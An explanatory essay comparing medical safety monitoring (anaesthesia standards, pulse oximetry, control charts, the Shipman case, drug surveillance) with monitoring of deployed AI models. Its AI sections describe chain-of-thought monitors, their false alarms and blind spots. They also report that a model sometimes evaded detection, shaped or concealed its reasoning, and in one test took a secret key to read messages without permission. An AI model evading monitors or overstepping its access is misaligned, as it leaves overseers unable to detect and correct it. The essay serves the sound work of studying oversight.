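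But people can keep a queue short by approving changes without reading them, and a short queue is then as misleading as a normal total phenytoin level in a patient with too much of the active drug. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, which does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But in a study with 1,053 paid testers, people rejected about 17 per cent of planted dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the exact rates may not carry over. Besides measuring the queue, a team that relies on review should still plant some harmless test errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

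### Share of users reached

The share of users with access is the easiest dose to control, at least while the developer runs the model on its own servers. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that an automated check replaced most requests for approval. It introduced the change in steps, starting with individual and team plans and letting large organisations opt in, and announced in October that the change would reach most of its other apps. If users are alike and each user's accidents harm only that user, giving 1 per cent of them access should cause about 1 per cent of the harm of a full release, and the developer can measure the accident rate before going further.

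The first people to volunteer for a new agent may be better than later users at catching its mistakes, though, so a low accident rate among them may not last. Exposure can also grow while the developer keeps the number of users fixed, because each user may give the agent more permissions and more work. Anthropic's economic research found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it in 2026, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

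Releasing an AI agent to a small share of users protects people least against deliberate misuse. If one user in 100,000 would use the agent to attack others, a release to 1 per cent of 100 million users would include about ten such people, and each could harm many who had never used it. Doctors can start a patient on a low dose of lithium because the amount in one tablet limits the harm it can do. A small release could offer the same protection only if the developer restricted what any one user's agent can reach.

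## Monitoring vital signs and monitoring a model's reasoning

A doctor can wait several days for a lithium level to settle before changing the dose, but an anaesthetist has only minutes to act when a patient stops receiving oxygen, because brain damage can quickly follow. Nobody can fully explain how the drugs produce unconsciousness, but an explanation would be of little use here, since the anaesthetist needs to notice that the oxygen is low and restore it.

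### What an anaesthetist watches

During an operation, the anaesthetist monitors the patient's oxygenation, breathing, circulation and temperature. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, shines red and infrared light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe or the gullet. An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity.

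The anaesthetist can use these signs to decide what to correct without a theory of unconsciousness. If blood oxygen falls, the anaesthetist checks the tube and the gas supply and gives more oxygen. Islam and Auerbach point out in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that if blood pressure keeps falling, the patient may be bleeding somewhere the surgeon has not noticed.

The instruments differ in how much warning they give of cardiac arrest. In *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry*, Shosuke Takahashi of Kyushu University estimates that an ECG gives only about 10 seconds, an oximeter about a minute, and carbon dioxide monitoring several minutes.

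### The standards of 1986

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12 per cent of malpractice payouts. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, recalls that some practitioners left patients alone on a ventilator while they took a break. Others glanced around every five minutes, wrote down the vital signs and went back to a crossword.

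Eichhorn chaired a committee that wrote mandatory monitoring standards for Harvard's nine teaching hospitals in 1985. The committee expected resistance but met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986). In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards modelled on Harvard's. The first required qualified anaesthesia staff to stay in the room throughout. The second set these minimum requirements:

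| Function | Requirements in 1986 |
|---|---|
| Oxygenation | An analyser to measure oxygen in the gas supply; pulse oximetry encouraged |
| Breathing | Continual checks, and an alarm in case the ventilator became disconnected; capnography encouraged |
| Circulation | A continuous ECG; blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes |
| Temperature | A means of measuring it, for use when staff expected or suspected a change |

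The society made oximetry compulsory in 1989 and capnography later. Eichhorn stresses that the main aim was to make anaesthetists pay attention all the time, and that the equipment was a means to this. The society called its rules "standards of care" so that a doctor who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient would almost certainly lose a malpractice case.

### Whether monitoring saved lives

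Anaesthesia became much safer, but most of the improvement came too early for the standards to explain it. Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries*, combined 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anaesthetics. They estimated how many patients per million died solely because of the anaesthetic:

| Period | All countries | More developed countries | Less developed countries |
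|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 357 | No data |
| 1970s and 1980s | 52 | 32 | 101 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 34 | 25 | 141 |

About 94 per cent of the fall in the overall rate came between the first two periods, and the standards appeared more than halfway through the 1980s. Bainbridge and colleagues suggest many other possible causes, including better training, drugs, patient selection, infection control and critical care, but the studies lacked the detail to separate them. Patients also became sicker on average, so the crude rates may understate the improvement.

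Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, doubted that death rates had recently declined. He found that they had been fairly stable for decades, and that studies defined an anaesthetic death in different ways. This is a serious objection to the modest fall from 52 to 34, but different definitions are unlikely to explain the earlier sevenfold fall. Pandya, Majid and Desai, in *The Origins, Evolution, and Spread of Anesthesia Monitoring Standards*, estimate that anaesthesia now kills about one healthy patient in 400,000, perhaps a tenth of the rate in the early 1980s, and attribute much of the improvement to the standards.

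Harvard's records fit that view but do not prove it. Eichhorn reviewed over a million cases from 1976 to 1988 and found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen. Only one accident came after the hospitals adopted the standards in mid-1985, but the difference in accident rates before and after was not statistically significant. If the cases were spread evenly over the period, about a quarter of them came after the change. Even if the standards had no effect, there would be about a one in five chance that at most one of the 11 accidents fell in that quarter.

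Eichhorn finds better evidence in insurance premiums, which fell by 66 per cent for Harvard's anaesthetists between 1986 and 1991. Insurers had a financial reason to judge the risk correctly, so the fall is good evidence that costly accidents became rarer. It does not show that monitoring was the cause, because drugs and training were also improving then.

A Danish trial avoided that problem by randomly assigning 20,802 surgical patients to have pulse oximetry or not, during the operation and in the recovery room. Staff diagnosed hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, 19 times as often in the oximetry group. During operations, they diagnosed signs of a poor blood supply to the heart muscle in 12 patients in the oximetry group and 26 in the control group. Yet the same number of patients died in hospital in each group, and complications affected 10 per cent of the oximetry group and 9.4 per cent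 of the control group.

Most of the 19-fold difference reflects better detection, since staff without an oximeter had to rely on cruder signs such as skin colour. Smaller studies show that oximetry also reduces hypoxaemia itself. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) describes two such studies, with 235 patients in total, in which the control patients also wore oximeters but staff generally could not see their readings. Patients whose readings were visible had less hypoxaemia. The review covered five trials with 22,992 patients and found no evidence that oximetry improved the outcome of anaesthesia.

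That finding is stronger evidence about complications than about deaths. With about 10,400 patients in each group, the Danish result is compatible with anything from 0.2 percentage points fewer complications to 1.4 points more, so oximetry probably prevented no more than about one complication in fifty. But at a rate of 34 anaesthetic deaths per million, fewer than one such death would be expected in the entire trial. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate would require about 1.4 million patients in each group. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* likewise concludes that none of the trials was large enough to detect an effect on deaths.

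Monitoring probably prevented some rare disasters, such as a ventilator disconnection going unnoticed, but caused only a small part of the long fall in deaths. It may do more good where other care is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues note that all the trials took place in developed countries with high standards of anaesthesia and nursing.

### When a good reading misleads

Even a sign that predicts harm can be a bad target for treatment. People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce frequent extra beats, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave patients one of three drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats had become rarer to continue with an active drug or take a placebo.

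The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), records 63 deaths among 755 patients on these drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs had improved the proxy measure but increased deaths, and the researchers did not know why. Fainting and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning either.

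An instrument can also be accurate on average but fail for some patients. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study of patients whose oximeters showed a fairly safe oxygen saturation of 92 to 96 per cent. True saturation was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of the Black patients and 3.6 per cent of the white patients. Skin pigment affects how much light reaches the sensor.

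*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, published in 2026, compared 11,018 oximeter readings with direct measurements of oxygen in the blood. The readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin, but this made the devices miss low oxygen more often. The accuracy measure in manufacturing standards did not adequately reveal the problem, because it averages errors of all kinds and does not count missed cases. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found too little evidence to conclude firmly whether these errors lead to worse health.

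When a monitor sounds too many alarms, nurses can come to expect false ones and may respond slowly to a real one or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Islam and Auerbach cite a 1999 study of intensive care in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72 per cent of alarms required no change in care. At that rate, a nurse would hear about 13 alarms in an eight-hour shift, and about nine would require no change in care.

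### Reading a model's chain of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring is AI developers' counterpart to the anaesthetist's screen. A second AI model reads the reasoning that the first one writes as it works, and raises an alarm if it finds signs of misbehaviour. The monitor may also see the model's actions, such as the commands it runs. In September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring both the reasoning and the actions of GPT-6 Astra whenever the model used tools, inside the company and in its products. Within the company, the system can page staff, who can stop the work.

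A model's written reasoning is useful to a monitor because actions alone can be ambiguous. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its answers do not show whether it lacked the ability or deliberately underperformed, but its reasoning may. Other actions, such as deleting a database, are ones a monitor can object to without knowing the model's reasons.

A monitor for an AI agent must work faster than one in an operating theatre. An oximeter gives the anaesthetist about a minute to respond, but an agent can delete files in less than a second. A monitor that checks the record afterwards can help the developer prevent future accidents, but it has to check risky actions before they run to stop an accident from happening in the first place.

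Alarm fatigue carries over directly. In OpenAI's simulation of its own coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags against GPT-6 Astra, and less serious flags on about 7,400 tasks (13.6 per cent). A team that investigated every flag would examine more than 200 less serious cases for each serious one. OpenAI's system ranks alarms by urgency and pages the security team only for the most urgent. This saves the team's attention, but the ranking can be wrong. In some tests, the system gave deliberate sabotage too low a priority.

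### Better behaved but harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but acknowledged that its "monitorability has decreased". The model was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and when testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

Part of the reason is that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought were often short and left out evidence that a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol closed. The model can also do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's evaluations suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

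GPT-6 Astra also has more control over how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary problems and told them to reason in a particular form, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of similar, moderate length, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could also do so for other purposes, although following a harmless instruction is not itself deception.

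These results make the good news about alignment harder to interpret, because some of it is based on a monitor's flags. In the coding simulation, the monitor raised 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra. If it caught 90 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour, there were about 81 cases. For GPT-6 Astra to have misbehaved just as often, the monitor would have to have caught only about 42 per cent of its cases.

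A drop that large seems unlikely. Most serious flags concerned actions, such as uploading sensitive data without permission. In OpenAI's other tests, monitors that saw only actions did better with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor. So the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, however, argues that some behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

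### When the reading depends on who is watching

A patient's blood oxygen is the same whether or not anyone is looking at the screen. The researchers who hid oximeter readings from staff relied on this to compare the two groups. A model's written reasoning, however, may change when the model knows it is being monitored. In one of OpenAI's tests, just telling GPT-6 Astra about a monitor changed what it wrote. The problem resembles evaluation awareness, but it affects the reasoning that developers would read to find out whether a model behaves differently during a test.

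Training can also make a model's chain of thought a less reliable sign of its behaviour. If a developer penalised a model whenever its chain of thought mentioned cheating, the model might learn to stop cheating, or only to stop mentioning it, and the monitor would show the same improvement either way. CAST's doctors faced a similar ambiguity, because a patient whose extra beats had disappeared looked better but was more likely to die. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure of this kind on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Even so, the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

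A chain of thought can mislead without any intent to hide something. In a test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions, and the opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers. The model's chain of thought, even when long, often gave a justification that seemed independent of the opinion. A monitor could perform well on average and still miss this kind of influence, much as an oximeter can meet its accuracy standard and still miss low oxygen in patients with darker skin.

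### The case for monitoring anyway

An alarm is useful even when the lack of one is no evidence of safety. If a model writes that it intends to get around a security control, the developer has a reason to stop it, even if other models conceal such plans. Much of the misbehaviour OpenAI has found was also done openly. In one simulated task, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. Anaesthetic monitors, too, mostly protect patients from accidents that nobody is trying to hide.

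Hard tasks also limit concealment, because a model may need to write out its reasoning to complete them. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is encouraging, but the tests may have missed this ability, and more tasks will carry that risk if models keep getting better at working without written reasoning.

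Combining signs also helps. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors with access to the model's actions did much better than those with access only to its reasoning. A specialised monitor with the full record missed almost no sabotage, but it raised many false alarms, so it might be impractical for a large service. Anaesthetists also combine several instruments, partly because a fault in one is unlikely to affect them all. A monitor that checks both reasoning and actions has less of this protection, since the same model produces both.

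OpenAI treats the model's own alignment as the first layer of protection and monitoring as the second. It argues that better alignment justified the release despite weaker monitoring. This argument is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but less reassuring for a model that is badly aligned in a way the tests missed, because monitoring would then be the only protection. OpenAI has also said that it will not let monitoring weaken further beyond some limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations.

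### Signals inside the model

OpenAI is investigating an alternative called activation monitoring, which reads the numbers a model computes internally as it works. For example, researchers can collect these numbers while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, then train a small program to tell the two apart. They can then use the program to monitor the model in use, even when the model writes no reasoning. This is closer to measuring blood oxygen, because the internal numbers are not written for a reader.

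But such a program detects a pattern that accompanied dishonesty in its examples, which is still only a proxy for dishonesty. The pattern may be absent when a model deceives someone in an unfamiliar way. If developers trained a model until the alarm stopped, they could teach it to represent dishonesty differently, which would repeat the problem with chains of thought.

AI researchers also have no independent measurement against which to check the reading. Medical researchers discovered the oximeter's bias by comparing its readings with oxygen levels in blood samples. AI researchers can test a detector on misbehaviour that they have instructed or trained a model to commit, because they then know the right answer. They have no such check for misbehaviour they did not induce, so they cannot yet tell how often a detector that catches planted cases would miss real ones.

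## Statistical process control

A detector that misses an unknown share of a model's misbehaviour can still be useful if that share stays the same, because a sudden rise in alarms then means something has changed. Factories have used this reasoning since the 1920s in statistical process control, where they measure the output of a process repeatedly and look for a cause when the measurements vary more than usual. They need to know how much the process normally varies, but not how it works.

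### Ordinary variation and assignable causes

In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories asks the reader to write the letter *a* several times. No two letters come out the same, because the paper, the pencil and countless other things affect each one slightly. Shewhart called unknown influences of this kind chance causes. In most factories he also found larger influences that engineers could track down and remove, which he called assignable causes. Later writers often call the two kinds common causes and special causes. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001) illustrate the difference with five slightly different signatures by one of them and a sixth that a colleague forged.

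A manufacturer who confuses ordinary variation with an assignable cause wastes effort. If a bad batch results from ordinary variation, it has no special cause to correct, and only a change to the whole process will make such batches rarer. If it has an assignable cause, the manufacturer should find out what went wrong that day and doesn't need to redesign the process. Past measurements alone are usually enough to tell which case is more likely. Shewhart admitted that no statistical theorem could prove where ordinary variation ends, so limits had to be justified by how well they worked in practice.

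Shewhart's evidence came from telephone equipment. Engineers made 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of a cheaper insulating material and averaged them in groups of four. Several averages fell outside his limits, so the engineers searched for causes and removed several. In the next series every average lay inside the limits, and the engineers found no more causes to remove despite considerable further work. In a larger trial on about thirty mass-produced items, the average share of defective pieces fell from 1.4 per cent in 1923–24 to 0.8 per cent in 1926. That trial had no comparison group, so other improvements at the factories may explain part of the fall.

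### Building a control chart

A control chart is a graph of successive measurements with limits drawn on it. To make one, an engineer does the following:

1. Measure the same thing at regular intervals while the process is running normally.
2. Calculate the mean of the readings and their standard deviation.
3. Draw a line at the mean, and control limits three standard deviations above and below it.
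4. Plot each new reading, and look for an assignable cause when one falls outside the limits.

For a share of defective items, the limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the average share and n is the number of items inspected each time. Shewhart gives a year of figures for one type of apparatus. Inspectors found 63 defects in 5,797 pieces, or 1.09 per cent, and examined about 483 pieces a month. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.47 percentage points and the upper limit about 2.5 per cent. The lower limit would be negative, so the chart has none. May, at 3.0 per cent, and October, at 2.8, fall outside. A second type of apparatus also reached 3.0 per cent in February, but inspectors had examined only 99 pieces that month and found three defects, which is within the limits for so small a sample.

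The two bad months also widened the limits. Without those months, the average would be 0.72 per cent and the upper limit about 1.9. Limits calculated from a troubled period are too wide, so later trouble of the same size may pass as normal. The statistician W. Edwards Deming warned in the foreword to Shewhart's *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939) that any inference from a process that is not yet stable is "little better than conjecture".

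### False alarms and slow detection

If readings are independent and normally distributed, 0.27 per cent of them fall outside three standard deviations by chance, which is one false alarm in about 370 readings. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away and about 2.3 per cent of readings exceed it, so an alarm takes an average of 44 readings. After a shift of three standard deviations, it takes an average of only two readings. The chart therefore catches large, sudden faults much faster than small, lasting ones.

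Narrower limits are faster but produce more false alarms. Engineers can also add rules about patterns, such as a long run of readings on one side of the mean. *Shewhart ARL*, a guide from the software company SigmaXL, estimates the effect of using eight common rules together. A cumulative-sum chart does better than either, according to figures from JMP, another maker of statistical software:

| Alarm rule | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
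|---|---|---|
| Limits at two standard deviations | 22 | 6 |
| Limits at three standard deviations | 370 | 44 |
| Three standard deviations plus seven other rules | 88 | 10 |
| Cumulative sum | 465 | 10 |

An ordinary control chart treats each reading separately and forgets it. A cumulative sum adds up small excesses until they amount to convincing evidence. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the rule for detecting a rise:

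new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k),

where y is the reading's distance above the mean in standard deviations, and k is half the shift that the engineer wants to catch. To catch a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5. While the process is normal, y averages zero and the sum tends to fall by 0.5 at each reading, but it cannot go below zero. After the shift, y averages 1 and the sum rises by about 0.5 each time. With the alarm set at 5, as in the table, it sounds after about ten readings, although few of them would look unusual alone. A second sum detects falls in the same way.

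The floor at zero keeps a good period from masking a later decline. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes a version that also adjusts for how ill each patient was. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 1 per cent risk of dying adds 0.68 to the sum, while the death of a patient with a 50 per cent risk adds only 0.29.

### Harold Shipman's patients

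Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner (GP), murdered elderly patients for more than two decades before his arrest in 1998. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and identified another 45 as probable. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how Richard Baker compared the deaths that Shipman certified at home or in his practice with the number expected based on other local GPs. The comparison did not establish how any one patient died, but Baker used it to estimate an excess of 224 deaths among patients aged 65 or over, almost exactly the number of victims of that age that the inquiry confirmed a year later.

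A cumulative sum could in theory have raised an alarm about Harold Shipman at the end of 1985, thirteen years before his arrest. The inquiry counted 64 confirmed and probable victims up to then, so even the earliest alarm would have come too late for many victims. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) reports an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

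The comparison group was essential because control charts detect change rather than error. Shipman's killings began early in his career, so a chart based on his own record would have included murders in its baseline. Comparing him with other doctors avoided this problem, but would have failed if they had all been equally dangerous. Similarly, Mohammed and colleagues' chart of nine neonatal units, where between 15 and 28 per cent of the infants died, shows only ordinary variation. No unit stood out, but the chart does not establish that the care was good.

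Nobody could have run such a chart on GPs in 1985. Mohammed and colleagues say that their examples, including Shipman, use data available at the time, but Spiegelhalter and Best report that death rates for individual GPs had never been available. Researchers later obtained the rates by linking routine records, but only from 1993 onwards, so both may be partly right.

Those researchers tested cumulative sums on 1,009 GPs and got alarms for 12, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would have put more than 300 under suspicion. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than an accusation, and starting with the data and the mix of patients. Charting whole practices is unlikely to work better, because if one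 of seven equally busy doctors doubles the death rate among his own patients, the practice's rate rises by only a seventh.

Watching many measures multiplies false alarms, just as watching many doctors does. Since 2007, a cumulative-sum system covering 122 diagnoses and procedures has sent mortality alerts to English hospitals, and *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* credits it with a critical part in triggering the first investigation into severe failings at Stafford Hospital. If a hospital instead kept 122 ordinary charts with monthly readings and limits at three standard deviations, it would get a false alarm about every three months. To get only one in 370 months across all the charts, it would have to widen the limits to about 4.2 standard deviations, and a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 1,700 readings to detect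 instead of 44.

### Drift in medical AI

An AI program that predicts disease can get worse without anyone altering it, because the world around it changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of such change, or drift. The inputs may change, for example when a hospital begins to treat older patients. The outcome may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Or the relationship between inputs and outcome may change, for instance when doctors adopt a new treatment and the same test results no longer imply the same risk.

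They cite a review that found only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that clinicians' checks are often occasional and based on averages, which can hide a decline in a tool's performance for one group of patients. They propose formal tests with known error rates, first for a change in the data and then for a fall in performance larger than a tolerance chosen in advance.

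The main shortage is of correct answers to check predictions against, since a hospital may not learn for months whether a prediction was right. Suppose a program's accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent, and the hospital plots its accuracy on 100 checked cases each month. The chart's lower control limit is then 81 per cent, and it takes about nine months on average to signal the drop. With 400 checked cases a month, it takes less than two months.

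Charting the inputs to medical AI can warn of trouble before anyone knows the outcomes. Dolin and colleagues cite one study that used cumulative-sum charts to track drift in these inputs. However, a change in inputs may be harmless, and the chart may not show a change in what the inputs mean. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposals to predictive programs and exclude large language models, which are harder to chart because many of their answers cannot be scored simply as right or wrong.

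### When Claude's answers got worse

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.

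InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that the faults at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*). This was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared.

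Averaging can hide such a fault. Suppose a developer runs a test of 1,000 questions on which the model normally scores 90 per cent, and a bug lowers accuracy to 80 per cent on 16 per cent of requests. The overall score falls to 88.4 per cent, which is still inside the control limits, and a single run has only about a one in ten chance of setting off the alarm. A separate chart for the 160 affected questions would set it off about four times in five. But the developer would have to know in advance how to divide the requests, and charting every plausible division would produce false alarms, as the 122 hospital charts did.

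Something similar happened again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in its own products:

- On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
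- On 16 April it told the model to write much shorter messages.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its staff's use. The instruction to be brief had passed weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation only after running a wider set. It removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

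Better charts might have caught the deleted reasoning and the lost coding ability sooner, if Anthropic had been measuring the right things. They would have helped less with the change of 4 March, because a chart can show that quality has fallen but not whether the fall is acceptable in exchange for something else. Anthropic already knew that less reasoning made the model slightly less capable, and had judged the extra speed to be worth it. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the decision.

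### A baseline that lasts only weeks

Shewhart's factories made millions of the same telephone parts year after year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. With one reading a week, a cumulative sum chart would need about ten weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation, even if the developer had a perfect baseline from the first day.

Daily readings would leave enough time, but a baseline built from only a few of them is unreliable. A mean calculated from five readings is typically wrong by about 0.45 standard deviations. An error of that size roughly halves the average gap between false alarms on an ordinary chart, from 370 readings to about 180. With twenty readings, the gap is about 300. Hourly readings would build a baseline faster, but they would not be independent, because neighbouring hours resemble each other and people at work in the afternoon make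 different requests than people at home at night do. The usual false-alarm figures would therefore not apply.

An agent's success rate can change even when the model does not, because users change which tasks they give it. As they learn what it can do, they may give it harder tasks, which lowers the rate, or stop giving it the tasks it fails at, which raises the rate. A developer can separate these effects from a fault by running the same set of test tasks every day. However, the set will gradually stop resembling real use, and a model that recognises the tasks may behave differently on them.

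Another remedy is the kind of comparison that exposed Shipman. A developer could keep an older version of the model running, give both versions the same sample of current tasks, and chart the difference between their scores. Harder tasks would tend to lower both scores, while a fault in the new version would lower only that version's score. The comparison cannot reveal a weakness that both versions share, so it would have helped with the shorter messages of April 2026 only if the older version had not received the same instruction.

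Developers should also avoid setting a new baseline with every release. If each new model is half a standard deviation worse than the last on some measure, and each gets its own baseline, the charts may never signal, even though the total decline after six releases is three standard deviations. A chart that keeps one early model as its fixed reference would reveal the decline.

A count can also change because the measuring instrument changed. In OpenAI's coding simulation, serious flags fell from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for GPT-6 Astra. If flags occur independently, a count that averages 73 has a standard deviation of about 8.5 and a lower control limit of about 47, so the drop is well outside ordinary variation. But a control chart could not show how much of the drop came from the model's behaviour and how much from the monitor's weaker view of that behaviour.

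## Surveillance after release

A control chart can detect changes only in what people already measure. When a West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in October 1957, few countries counted birth defects. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and about 10,000 children worldwide were born with damage, many with shortened or missing limbs. Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately connected the defects to the drug in 1961, and the company withdrew it in West Germany that November. They noticed the link partly because such defects were so rare that a few cases stood out.

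Ordinary trials of the time would not have revealed this harm, because they left out pregnant women. Trials also often leave out children and frail old people. Other harms are too rare to show up in a trial of a few thousand people, or take too long to appear. From the 1940s, for example, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriage. It caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters, and nobody recognised the link until 1971, when those daughters were in their teens and twenties.

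### Collecting suspicions

After thalidomide, several countries asked doctors to report suspected drug reactions. Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964, and the World Health Organization started pooling national reports in 1968. Under this system, called spontaneous reporting, doctors and now patients send a report whenever they suspect a drug has caused a reaction. They don't need proof, so the reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. However, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported.

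Regulators search the reports for disproportionality, meaning that one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose a database holds 400 reports on a drug, 20 of which mention liver injury, and 100,000 reports on all other drugs, 500 of which do. The proportional reporting ratio is

(20/400) / (500/100,000) = 5% / 0.5% = 10.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 15.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio is a signal to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug harms livers, because doctors may prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already diseased. The ratio also doesn't give a patient's risk. The database doesn't record how many people took the drug, so the 20 reports could come from ten thousand patients or ten million.

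Under-reporting distorts the ratio only when it is uneven. If doctors report 6 per cent of every kind of reaction to every drug, the ratio is unaffected. But if a news story prompts them to report 20 more liver injuries, the count becomes 40 out of 420 and the ratio rises to 19, although the drug is no more dangerous. The ratio can also be too low. If the drug also causes a mild rash that adds 1,600 reports, the original 20 liver injuries become 1 per cent of its reports, and the ratio falls to 2.

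Active surveillance avoids some of these problems by searching health records without waiting for anyone to suspect a drug. In 2007 the US Congress told the FDA to build such a system, now called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the FDA's search on them and send back summary counts. Because the FDA knows how many patients are in each group, it can compare how often people on different drugs develop an illness. The drugs weren't assigned at random, so the groups may still differ in other ways.

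### Rofecoxib and the common illness

Congress acted partly because of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as an alternative to older drugs that can cause bleeding in the stomach. In VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis published in November 2000, rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, and the published paper left out three of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was true. The FDA did not add the findings to the drug's label until April 2002.

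The answer came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, which gave 2,586 people either the drug or a placebo. Those on rofecoxib had 46 heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots, compared with 26 among those on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events for every 100 patients treated for a year. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

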